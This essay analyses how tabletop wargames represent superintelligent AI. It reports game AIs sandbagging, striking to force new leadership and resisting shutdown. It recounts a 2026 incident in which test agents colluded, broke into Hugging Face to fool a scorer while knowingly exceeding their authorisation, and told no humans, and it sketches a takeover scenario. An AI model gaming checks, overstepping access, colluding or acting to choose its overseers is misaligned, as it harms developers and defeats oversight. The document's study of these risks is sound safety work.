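How much you can learn from a missing move depends on how likely the players were to find it. Suppose you think a certain move has a 50% chance of working for the AI, and then nobody succeeds with it in 30 games. The table shows the updated probability that the move would work, using invented chances of a player finding it and assuming the games are independent.

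| Chance that a player finds the move in one game, if it would work | Chance that all 30 games miss it, if it would work | Your new estimate that it would work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 21% | 18% |
| 1% | 74% | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 49.9% |

If one player in five would think of a move and carry it out, 30 games without a success are strong evidence that the move doesn't work. If the move is as unlikely as move 37, 30 games are almost no evidence, and it would take about 7,000 to have an even chance of seeing it once. The figure from Go may not carry over to politics, but the moves that make a superintelligence worth worrying about are presumably closer in likelihood to move 37 than to a move one player in five would find.

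If similar people play every game, they will tend to overlook the same things, so each extra game adds less than the table implies. Ten games with ten different kinds of player would probably reveal more than thirty with the same kind.

### When an ordinary plan is enough

These difficulties matter much less if an AI could win with a plan that an ordinary person can think of. People have overthrown governments and emptied banks with such plans. Vinge's own essay makes this kind of argument. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The captive is no cleverer than the reader but has a great deal of time, and Vinge argues that over the years the captive could surely find some "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally lead to freedom.

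Several of the AIs' successes in tabletop exercises also required little cunning. In Mowshowitz's session they only had to appear helpful, and the AI that exploited each quarrel among the humans was using an old political tactic. If a mediocre plan defeats competent opponents, the existence of better plans does not make them any safer. The game has therefore exposed a real weakness, provided that it meets the premises of the lower-bound argument.

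There may also be a limit to how much better a superintelligence's plans can be than a person's. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the argument that, beyond a certain point in the future, uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help. AI Impacts, a research group, gives pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path any further. If politics is similar, a superintelligence can't foresee the distant consequences of a bribe much better than a person can.

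The limit on foresight is a good reason to doubt intricate master plans like those of film villains. But a pinball player doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because the flippers let them redirect the ball. A strategist who notices every change and responds well can win without seeing far ahead, and an AI might do both much better than people. The limit on foresight therefore narrows the gap between a human player and a superhuman AI only where a plan has to run without correction.

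An ordinary plan is most informative when it works even though everyone can foresee it. Suppose the players all understand that handing their decisions to an AI is dangerous, but do it anyway because their rivals are doing it. This result doesn't depend on a clever move by the AI player, so a cleverer player isn't needed to produce it. Real governments would face the same pressure, and would find it harder to escape than to fix a vulnerability that someone had pointed out.

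A plan that depends on surprise is different, because people can prepare for it once they know about it. If an AI player wins by planting a backdoor, companies can start to search for backdoors. This is perhaps the best argument for playing such games. The designers could repeat the exercise, adding a defence after each loss, until the AI player can't win any more. But the last few games would not be a valid safety test, because the defences cover only what people can think of, as Arenamontanus argued about lists of AI-box methods.

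Some plans also look ordinary only because a generous ruling lets the player skip the hard part, such as breaking into a bank's computers.

Even when a player's plan needs no such help, it doesn't show which plan a real AI would choose, because a more capable AI may have better options. Defending against the player's plan is still worthwhile, but a government that spends its whole budget on preventing the exact coup a player staged may be preparing for the wrong attack.

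Vinge didn't think the fast captive was the right model for the most advanced systems. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, clearly thinking it would not. If a superintelligence differs from people as people differ from dogs, players can still find weaknesses that any competent schemer could use, but they would have about as much chance of working out the AI's actual strategy as a dog has of understanding why its owner takes it to the vet.

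## Speed and numbers: one slow player for many fast copies

Even a player who thought of the right plan would be far slower than an AI at working it out. Alan Turing noticed a similar handicap in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass as a human. Turing wrote that a man trying to pass as the machine would make "a very poor showing", because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

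In one of the paper's sample questions, the respondent has to add 34,957 to 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. A machine can imitate a person like this by pausing and making a mistake, but a person has no similar way to imitate a machine's speed and accuracy.

In principle, a human player could make exactly the moves an AI would make by working through a language model's calculations with pencil and paper. Turing explained that any digital computer can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart", if it has enough storage and the right program. A clerk with a rule book and unlimited paper can do the same. But if the model needed 100 billion multiplications to produce a word, a player doing one per second without sleep would take about 3,000 years to produce the first word.

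### A rule from Wizard of Oz studies

Software designers have used people to imitate unbuilt computer systems since the 1970s. In these "Wizard of Oz" studies, a hidden person, the wizard, produces the system's responses, usually without the users' knowledge. To test a "listening typewriter" in the early 1980s, researchers had people dictate into a microphone while a typist in the next room typed whichever of their words the imaginary machine was supposed to know.

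*Simulating speech systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reviewed the technique and gave preconditions for using it, which *Leveraging the Wizard of Oz Method for Stimulating Design* (Baudoux and Gronier, 2025) still treats as fundamental. It must be possible to simulate the future system "given human limitations", to specify how it will behave, and to make the simulation convincing. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, gives an example that fails the first condition. If the future system will do heavy work on a database, there is little point in letting a person imitate it freely, because nobody could do the work in a realistic time.

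An exercise about superintelligence breaks this rule on purpose. No person can do what the system would do, and nobody can specify its behaviour, because the game is meant to explore that behaviour. The designers don't have to fool anyone, though, because all the participants know that a person is playing the AI.

Human limitations cause trouble even when the imaginary system is modest. Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 20 researchers and designers who had worked on Wizard of Oz studies. The most common problem, mentioned by nine of them, was delays caused by the wizard. Some wizards were slow because they had to type, had too much to watch at once, or had too little training. Seven of the 20 also found it hard to keep the wizard's behaviour consistent.

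Simulating one program can take several people. Baudoux and Gronier asked 17 architects to design a house, each in a 90-minute session, with an AI assistant that was secretly played by four students in another room. The students turned the architects' sketches into clean plans and 3D models and added pictures for inspiration. One searched for pictures, one drew the plans, one built the model, and a coordinator helped interpret the sketches and sent out the results. The students had passed a selection test and trained for the job, and they delivered a new set of images every five minutes and 14 seconds on average. None of the architects worked out that people were involved, though a few were suspicious.

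The illusion held partly because the architects didn't mind waiting five minutes for something they hadn't requested. When they asked for a particular image, they found the assistant too slow. The students also sent out some models before finishing the updates. So four trained people could just about keep up with one person drawing, whereas in a tabletop exercise one untrained person stands in for a whole population of AI systems.

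Wizards have trouble imitating a machine's mistakes as well as its speed. According to *Design by simulation*, a person playing a speech recogniser that gets 95% of its known words right finds it almost impossible to fail on a random 5%. The handbook suggests that a wizard who types fast enough can leave the errors to a program. Something similar might help when the AI has uneven abilities. A player can't stop reading people's faces, even if the AI would be bad at it, but the facilitator could add the failures afterwards, for example by ruling that one in five of the AI's guesses about an official's mood was wrong.

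### How large the gap is

In the *AI 2027* forecast, the superhuman coder runs as 200,000 copies, which the forecast treats as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast as normal. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. These numbers are all assumptions about the future.

At 50 times human speed, each copy has 12.5 years to think during a three-month turn. If it never rests, that is as many hours as a person with an ordinary job works in about 55 years. The player has 30 minutes for the same turn, and the 300,000 copies together have nearly 4 million years.

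Much of this gap affects everyone at the table, because the person playing the President has the same half-hour. The AI player lacks the AI's 50-fold speed advantage over the President. To restore it, a designer would have to give the AI player 25 hours per turn or cut the President's half-hour to 36 seconds.

Existing systems make the assumptions easier to believe than they were in 2025. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested produced words more than 500 times as fast as the debaters they beat, although writing quickly isn't the same as thinking quickly. Fable 5.2 used more than 1,000 subagents to build an operating system in eight days. If the subagents all ran throughout, they did about 22 years of work, but they were still far fewer than 300,000 copies.

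Fast thinking doesn't make everything else happen faster, though. An AI that needs Congress to pass a law has to wait for Congress to meet. Suppose a project would take a team working at human speed one year. The table shows how long it would take an equally able AI team that thinks 50 times as fast, depending on how much of that year the human-speed team spends waiting for other people, experiments or deliveries.

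| Share of the year spent waiting | Time the AI team needs | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 50 times |
| 1% | 11 days | 34 times |
| 10% | 43 days | 8 times |
| 50% | 186 days | 2 times |

The forecast allows for such delays. It assumes that the 200,000 superhuman coders speed up progress on AI algorithms only about fourfold, and the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 about fiftyfold, because they are short of computing power for experiments. A player's slowness therefore distorts the game a great deal when the AI is looking for flaws in software or going through stolen correspondence, and hardly at all when it is waiting for a vote.

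### More time for the player

A designer could supply the missing 25 hours by having the group play one turn a week. The AI player could then spend more than half of each working week on a move, while everyone else took half an hour. This would give the player as much time, relative to the President, as a single copy running at 50 times human speed. A game of eight turns would last two months.

Chess gives some idea of how much better the moves would be, because the same people play it both quickly and slowly. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied games in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, but his rated skill was only slightly lower. This suggests that a grandmaster relies heavily on recognising familiar patterns, which takes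 very little time.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that grandmasters seldom examine more than 100 continuations before choosing a move, and that top players search about as widely and deeply as amateurs. Unlike amateurs, top players quickly turn their attention to good moves. An amateur given 50 times as long to think would probably spend most of that time on moves a grandmaster would never consider.

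Extra time does help. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to find the blunders that 23 grandmasters made in slow and rapid games. They made substantially more blunders in rapid games, and larger ones. This suggests that giving the AI player 25 hours would remove mistakes more reliably than it would produce new ideas. The player might notice, for example, that the Treasury could trace a payment, or that two steps of the plan depend on the same official.

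The comparison with Kasparov may understate how much extra time helps the AI player. Kasparov could play well at speed because he had been learning chess patterns since childhood. Nobody has that sort of experience of being a superintelligence, so the AI player has to reason things out slowly, as a beginner does. But time alone did little for Go professionals in the decades before superhuman programs, so there is probably a limit to how much it can help.

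A weekly schedule also gives the player no extra time during a meeting. If an official leaves a negotiation for ten minutes to consult a colleague, an AI running at 50 times human speed has the equivalent of over eight hours to prepare for the official's return. A player who has thought about the meeting all week still has only ten minutes to respond to what the official has just said.

### More people on the AI's side

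The obvious way to represent many copies is to add people. The best-known trial of a large team in chess also involved Kasparov, who in 1999 played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who had a day to vote on each move. Four young players published recommendations for the team, which argued about the moves on public message boards. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

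The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but 50,000 weaker players together still didn't match Kasparov. One close game can't show how much a crowd adds, especially since team members could also use chess programs.

Much of the crowd's strength seems to have come from a few people. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, suggested the crowd's tenth move, which was new, and the voters followed her. Without somebody like Krush, a crowd can fail to use a good idea that a few of its members have. If each of 50,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of thinking of a certain move, about five will think of it. Those five then have to convince everyone else, because a vote favours moves that occur to many people.

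The proposal to let an online audience play the AI in a megagame has similar strengths and weaknesses. Hundreds of people could together follow every conversation in the room and draft a separate message to each participant. Some of them would know things the designers never thought to ask about. In this respect a crowd may even be better than an equal number of copies of one model, which all have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

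Copies can work together more easily than a crowd, though, because they start with the same information and can share what they learn without discussion. A crowd has to argue, and if it argues in public, its opponents can follow along. Kasparov could read the World's message boards, and the people playing the Pentagon could watch the audience's chat. An online audience would probably also include people who would make the AI do something stupid for fun.

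A private team of about ten would avoid most of these problems. The students who imitated the design assistant each had one task, and a coordinator combined their results. A team playing the AI could work the same way, with one member planning cyberattacks while another writes to senators. This would reproduce some of an AI's ability to do many things at once, but the plans would still be limited to what ten people can think of.

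### Humanity as the fast mind

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, suggests that speed and numbers could achieve much more than this. The humans in it have an average IQ of 140 but are otherwise ordinary. When the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, people work out that it is a message, and eventually that their universe is a simulation on a computer belonging to much slower aliens outside it. They deduce how the outside world works, get access to the aliens' version of the internet and use it to build their own machines there. By then three days have passed for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity.

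The story puts the reader on the AI's side of the gap. To the aliens, the escape would look like the work of an incomprehensible mind, but it is the result of many generations of human research. Similarly, people today probably aren't born much cleverer than people were in 1700, but they can do things that nobody then could have planned, because knowledge accumulates. With enough time, a society of ordinary minds might reach ideas that seem to require a better kind of mind.

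However, the story assumes a speed-up of about 60 billion, which fits half a billion years into three days. In the same three days, an AI running at 50 times human speed would have 150 days. Its 300,000 copies would have over 120,000 years between them, but they would all be thinking at once, and they still couldn't make a discovery that depends on ten earlier ones until those ten had been made. The humans in the story also succeed at every stage because Yudkowsky wrote it that way, much as a facilitator might rule that a cyberattack works.

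A player given 25 hours or ten colleagues still can't reproduce this accumulation of knowledge. The extra time or help should produce a more careful plan of a familiar kind, but not a new science. If a facilitator thinks the AI would have developed a new science by the sixth turn, the facilitator has to declare that it exists and decide what it makes possible.

### Thousands of AIs or a few blocs

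A designer also has to decide whether all these copies are on the same side. In the tabletop session with the alarmed Chinese government, the AI player ran several AIs with different system prompts, and the AIs often conflicted with each other. A participant's account of the session started a dispute about whether several AIs were enough.

One commenter expected most of an AI's goals to come from its system prompt and surrounding software rather than its weights, with the developer's specification mainly setting limits on those goals. The world would then contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AI systems with different goals, much as two competing companies can use the same model today. The commenter thought that a game with one to four AIs left out most of these goals, and that a less centralised game would be more interesting.

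Someone who knew the game replied that it had contained thousands or millions of factions, but very few of them mattered. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt, or a few variants designed to work together. They made up 20% of the world's AIs at first and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled something like 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. It was therefore reasonable to represent one to four factions, plus minor AIs that could cause trouble and give warnings.

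Economists estimate the effective number of competitors in a market by squaring each competitor's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The same method works for AI factions. Suppose the largest faction has 50% of the computing power, the next four have 10% each, and a million tiny factions share the rest. The result is 3.4, so this world is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal factions. If the largest has 20% and the next four have 17.5% each, the result is about 6. The exact split among the smaller factions is invented, but the results suggest that four is a reasonable number for the later part of that game and slightly too low for the beginning.

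Computing power isn't always a good measure of an AI's importance, though. A minor AI that advises one senator could reveal what the largest faction is doing, and that warning might matter far more than the AI's share of the world's chips would suggest. Another reply said the game had tried to represent such outsiders. During one phase, a single AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest because its developer hadn't released it. During another, the public had access to the most advanced models. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome, but they could have if there had been a pause. The reply accepted that no game can list millions of goals.

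The dispute partly depends on where an AI's goals come from. If they come from the prompt, copies that work for rival companies are rivals too. But if training has given every copy the same hidden aim, they may cooperate as one faction regardless of their prompts. Nobody knows which is more likely for future systems, so a designer could roll dice to decide, as the AI 2027 exercise already does for the AI's values.

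If the dice produce several factions, it is better to split them among players. A player who runs two rival AIs knows both their plans, so neither AI can surprise the other. Giving each large faction its own player would take three or four of the fourteen seats, but the AIs could then bargain with and deceive each other, which a single player can only describe.

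## How games understate or caricature AI agency

Each AI in a game behaves the way its player thinks an AI would, however many people play the AIs. A game can understate an AI's agency (its capacity to choose actions in pursuit of an aim) by reducing the AI to a technology or a dice roll that can never respond to the other players. It can also make the opposite mistake and caricature that agency by turning the AI into a human conspirator with one voice, a secret plan and a wish to survive or rule.

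### An AI that cannot respond

A game format that grew out of emergency planning can easily understate AI agency. A hurricane doesn't respond to an evacuation plan, so planners lose little by deciding its path in advance. The Day After AGI exercises that RAND runs on its *Infinite Potential* platform have a similar structure. Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security. They receive a scenario with an acute crisis, discuss courses of action that their staffs present, and recommend a response. No participant chooses the AI's next move in response to the committee's decisions.

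Scripting the AI is a sensible way to study how officials reason in a crisis, but it could make the officials' measures look more effective than they would be. Suppose the committee orders stricter safety tests. A scripted AI won't behave well during the tests and badly afterwards unless the scenario's writers planned for it, and it won't offer the committee a deal or stop working in protest. Intelligence Rising has the same gap, because its safety roll comes only at the end.

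A designer can also understate agency by letting the AI act too late. One plan for a successor to The Endgame has the AI team start more or less as spectators and gain abilities as the companies build better models. Its designer thought it unrealistic for an autonomous superintelligence to be running in an infected data centre by early 2027. That is reasonable, but an AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to do things its developer never wanted, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

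### Lending the AI a human mind

Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for assuming that an opponent reasons the way you do. An analyst who would never risk a war over a small island may assume that the enemy wouldn't either, but can at least check this against the enemy's past decisions. A person playing a superintelligence has no past decisions to check, so when somebody threatens to switch the AI off, the player is likely to imagine how they would feel about dying.

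Some motives that look human do follow from an AI's goals. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal while it is off. But survival is then only a means to that goal, so if a copy could finish the work, or humans credibly promised to finish it, the AI would have no reason left to resist shutdown. A player who keeps resisting at that point is probably attributing their own fear of death to the AI.

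This doesn't apply to Adler, whose dice roll had already made survival one of his character's values.

A facilitator could find out which kind of survival a player has in mind by offering the AI a believable deal in which it shuts down and gets everything else it wants.

Players also feel pressure to entertain the other participants, who have given up an afternoon to take part, and an AI that schemes and makes demands is more entertaining than one that quietly does its job. This pressure differs from mirror-imaging because the player may know that a real AI would be duller.

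### What AI players have done

The following cases come from brief comments by people who played in the games or heard about them, so fuller accounts might change the verdict on any of them.

In one AI Futures exercise, every AI was misaligned, and the AIs basically refused to build superintelligent successors because they didn't think they could control them. This fits their assigned goals, though a film villain would have seized the extra power without hesitating. A misaligned AI has the same problem its developers had, since its successor might not share its goals.

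The players' reasoning is also suspiciously close to the argument that people worried about AI make to human developers. It may still be right, but people who discussed the game suggested several reasons why an AI might reason differently. An AI may expect that if it refuses to build a successor, a rival company's AI will build one anyway, which is how human developers justify racing. Companies will also tend to select AIs that believe whatever makes them productive, such as that their current methods will keep a successor under control. And if making a successor safe is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly smarter machine might be able to do it.

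One reply to the first of these points was that humans race partly because they are unsure how great the danger is. If the danger is real, more capable AIs should become surer of it, and they may also be better at coordinating. A reply to the last was that if a company tells an AI to make AI more capable and it works on controlling its successor instead, it has already refused in the relevant sense.

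Whether the AIs could have held to a joint refusal depends on how many people played them, which the account leaves out. If one person played all of them, as in the game with the alarmed Chinese government, they could agree without negotiating. Real AIs at rival companies would each have to trust that the others weren't secretly carrying on. The motive for refusing seems well derived from the AIs' goals, but the agreement may have been easy because one person was playing every AI.

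In another game, the AI on the Western side was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability. Its allies were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. Afterwards, the person playing the AI explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

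Holding back could serve that aim, and announcing it is more honest than sandbagging in secret, which would be far more useful to a plotter. But the allies apparently learned the reason only after the game, which is odd because an AI that wanted a smooth transition would have had a strong reason to explain itself before its frightened allies did something rash. The player may have tried to explain, and the allies may not have believed it, because a misaligned AI could say the same thing. The player may instead have saved the explanation for the end because it made a good twist, in which case the silence had more to do with drama than with the AI's goals.

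The allies' reaction is informative whatever the player's motives were. They expected a scheming AI, so they interpreted an openly cautious one as scheming. Real officials might make the same mistake, so a game's human characters can caricature the AI even when the AI's player does not.

A third player had the American AI go on a kind of strike after the US administration took over the company. The AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. According to a participant, the AI was aligned with its specification, including the specification's concern for human flourishing, but it also tended toward "myopic reward hacking", which means taking any available shortcut to a high score on the task at hand.

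The character's concern for human flourishing could justify refusing to make an untrustworthy leadership more powerful, but it is less clear that it justifies demanding new leaders. An AI that declines a job leaves the humans to decide what happens next, while one that declines until they change their leaders is trying to choose who governs it. The character's other motive, the desire for a high score on its current task, weighs against striking at all, because a strike earns it nothing. In the participant's account, only the concern for human flourishing seems to have driven the character's actions, although the player may have shown the other motive in moves that nobody wrote down.

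The participant didn't think the game was realistic either, and called the starting mixture of values optimistic.

The Endgame's playtest failed at an earlier stage. The players couldn't agree whether the AI team was a machine or a group of criminals, so the team had no settled goals to guide its moves. Their confusion suggests a useful check on any AI player, which is whether its moves would still make sense if a gang of talented hackers made them. If they all would, the player has probably contributed nothing specific to AI. An AI's situation differs from a gang's in ways that ought to affect its choices. For example, its developer can retrain it, read much of its reasoning and run it thousands of times in situations that it can't distinguish from real ones.

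All of these moves, good and bad, required somebody to play the AI. Using dice rolls to determine whether the AI is safe avoids the theatrical strike, but it also means the AI can't refuse to build its successor.

### What real agents did in July 2026

Game designers can now draw on a real incident as well as their imagination. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, one of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

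OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing mark anyway.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their fellow agents or strengthening the group. The categories overlap because one agent could have several motives.

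The check that they feared didn't exist. Had they simply handed in the answers they already had, they would have passed.

The table compares these agents with the conspirator of the caricature.

| The conspirator | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Speaks with one voice | Divided up the work, followed several coordinators and sometimes fell into conflict |
| Has a secret master plan | Often joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful |
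| Wants above all to survive | In some cases risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result |
| Wants to rule | Mostly wanted to get a passing mark |
| Deceives people | Tried often to get past automated checks, but rarely reasoned about deceiving people |

An AI agent's willingness to end its own run would be especially hard for a person to play. One agent judged it had little chance of passing its own task and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Other agents strongly pressured those nearly out of resources to volunteer. But the end of a run isn't death in any clear sense, because the same model goes on running elsewhere. Seeing these agents as heroes would be a mistake, because it would only replace one human character with another.

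The agents' ethics were equally hard to role-play. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another went ahead, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get around security, and the first agent obeyed. The group was trying to get into private data by other means at the time, an inconsistency that would probably seem implausible in a script.

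None of the agents whose records METR examined told a human what was going on. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six in which an agent considered it. The reasons for not reporting included that it wasn't the agent's task and that the agent saw no easy way to do it. Someone playing an AI this way would have to spend the game going along with the other AIs and never quite deciding to betray anyone, and few people would volunteer for that role.

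An expert would probably have played these agents wrongly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists what she got wrong before she joined the investigation as one of its three researchers. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers. She was surprised by how much the agents messaged one another and how readily they helped one another to their own detriment. Someone with her knowledge who played an OpenAI agent in a tabletop exercise that June would presumably have acted on those assumptions, and the other players would have had no reason to object.

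A designer should draw only limited lessons from the incident. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol in a summary with the same title. Most of the rest came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so the incident is largely evidence about one unusual model under strange conditions.

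Later systems might also be more like the conspirator. Cotra thinks agents like these could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they had happened to focus on people instead of the scorer. She argues that with another jump in ambition and deceptiveness, agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and end up controlling the company as it handed over more of its work. She considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a judgement about how far motives and abilities have moved, and the record of one week can't confirm it. Still, her scenario is a better script for an AI player than the usual one, because it shows how an AI gets from small aims to large ones.

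### The dispute over "going rogue"

Many news reports described the agents as having "gone rogue". Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to this in *The ‘War Games’ problem*, an article first published in The Conversation and reprinted by other outlets in October 2026. In Mapping Ignorance's version, he calls going rogue "something only humans do". He thinks the phrase makes agents seem beyond the control of the companies that built them. In his view, a company that doesn't specify what its software may do shouldn't be surprised when the software tries everything that might achieve its goal.

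The name for this problem comes from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer plays a nuclear war game while controlling real missiles. The computer is trying to win the game somebody asked it to play and has no grudge against humanity, which makes it much less theatrical than most machines in films.

Others have made similar objections. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) advises journalists on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further and describes the agents' behaviour as "obedience, not rebellion". It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the agents broke out of confinement only to better serve an assigned goal.

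A tabletop exercise with a villainous AI can have the effect that Desai fears. The person playing the head of the AI company becomes a victim, and the group discusses how to fight the AI instead of asking who gave it internet access. A facilitator could counter this by requiring the company's players to state, before each turn, what their AI is allowed to access and who is monitoring it.

But "obedience" is a poor description of what METR found. The agents noted in their reasoning that the user had authorised them to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face, so they understood the limit when they crossed it. The Social Europe article mentions that a minority refused to take part. Those agents were refusing an invitation from other agents, so they may have been more obedient than the 700 who accepted, even though their refusal looks like agency by the article's own test.

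Pursuit of a fixed goal doesn't fully explain agents' behavior either. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to spend effort on others' tasks or to sacrifice its own chances for their sake. METR found agents doing both, sometimes while noting that they wouldn't benefit. Desai could answer, plausibly, that training had given the agents a habit of cooperation, but a player who knew only the assigned goal wouldn't have guessed that.

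The best reply to the objection is therefore Goedecke's argument, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026), that treating AI agents as broadly human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as programs that repeat patterns from their training data. Someone who treats them as human-like would expect them to form hierarchies, make sacrifices for the group, argue and sometimes refuse. Goedecke wrote before Desai's article appeared and wasn't answering it. He doesn't claim that agents have feelings, and he points out that people find it useful to say that Amazon "wants" something although a company has no thoughts.

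This is a serious argument for letting a person play the AI, but it explains the incident a little too easily. People sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so almost any mixture of the two looks human afterwards. In some respects, the agents were unlike a human crowd. METR didn't notice any of them free-riding (benefiting from the common work while leaving it to others). If 700 people had broken into a company over a weekend, at least one would probably have told somebody outside the group. Cotra's wrong guesses are another reason for caution, because she was a specialist and still made ordinary human assumptions about what someone in the agents' position would want.

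Part of the dispute is about the word "rogue", which can mean acting outside one's authority or turning against one's makers for ends of one's own. The agents clearly did the first, but METR's findings don't establish the second. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful ways to do so. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, observes that people first discussed such behaviour as agents getting around safeguards and now cite it as evidence that capable systems may become hard to control. A tabletop exercise makes the same shift when its AI goes from exceeding its authority to turning against its makers between turns, without anyone deciding that its goals have changed.

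### Random goals and written briefs

Designers already use two remedies for caricature: drawing the AI's goals at random and giving the player a published model specification as a brief.

Assigning goals at random keeps the AI players from all choosing the same villain. It also makes the human players less sure of what they face, as the allies of the sandbagging AI discovered. However, a goal on a card is only a few words long, and the player has to act on it for four hours. "Wants to survive" leaves open whether a copy counts as survival. "Wants a high score" leaves open whether the AI cares about other agents' scores, which turned out to matter a great deal in July. Players fill such gaps without noticing, mostly with human answers.

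A specification contains far more detail, and the other participants can hold the player to it. They can ask which principle justified a strike, for example, and the player has to find one. But a specification describes how a model should behave, so it is a good guide only if the AI is aligned. Most exercises want to explore an AI whose training went wrong. An agent that recognises a limit and then crosses it because its peers are doing so isn't following any specification. Long documents also leave room for interpretation, so a clever player can find a passage to support nearly anything.

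So both remedies change the AI's goals, but a human still decides how it pursues them. Designers could narrow that gap by specifying in the brief what players now decide unconsciously: whether the AI cares what happens after its current task ends, whether it treats other copies as itself, as colleagues or as competitors, and what it does when it notices that a forbidden action would be useful. METR's findings suggest answers for one kind of agent in one kind of test. For anything more capable, designers would be guessing, but putting their guesses in the brief would let others see and challenge them.

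Designers could also easily test how much depends on the player. Before the exercise starts, they could give the same brief to five people in separate rooms and ask each for the AI's first three moves. If the answers differ widely, the course of the game will depend heavily on who plays the AI, and the designers shouldn't attribute the outcome to the goals in the brief. Agreement would be less conclusive, because the moves could follow from the brief or from ideas about AI that all five people picked up from the same films.

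## Other ways of representing the AI

If different people would play the same brief differently, a designer has good reason not to rely on any one of them. Extra time or a larger team gives a player some of an AI's speed and numbers, and if the designer also wants abilities that nobody in the room has, the facilitator can rule that the AI has them. Designers can also script the AI's actions, have an expert play the AI against novices, or give the role to a language model.

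### Granting success without naming the move

A facilitator can rule that the AI escapes from its data centre or persuades someone, without anybody explaining how. Such rulings keep a game going after the players run out of ideas, which happens early in a game about superintelligence. The facilitator is assuming that the AI would find a way even though the players can't.

This assumption determined the outcome of the Washington exercise in which the players unplugged every server in the world. The AI was still hiding on a few computers, and the players had also switched off the AI systems that might have been able to compete with it. They agreed that it would win and did not play out what followed.

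Players who thought that a hunted AI on a few computers was nearly harmless would have agreed that humanity had won, even after the same decisions and the same slow shutdown. If identical play can produce opposite results, the result mostly reflects what the players already believed. Those beliefs may deserve attention, given the players' expertise, but a designer can learn them by asking each person privately, which also stops people from deferring to the most famous person at the table.

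Dice make it harder to see that a game's result reflects the facilitator's assumptions. If the facilitator gives the AI a 70% chance of escaping, it will escape in about 70 of 100 games. The result also depends on how much the player explains. Suppose the player describes three steps, such as stealing a password, copying the weights and renting computers to run them, and the facilitator rolls at 70% for each. The chance of escape falls to 34%, about half what it would be if the player had just said "it escapes". This penalizes players for giving the details that a security team could learn from. A facilitator can avoid this by fixing the overall chance before asking for details.

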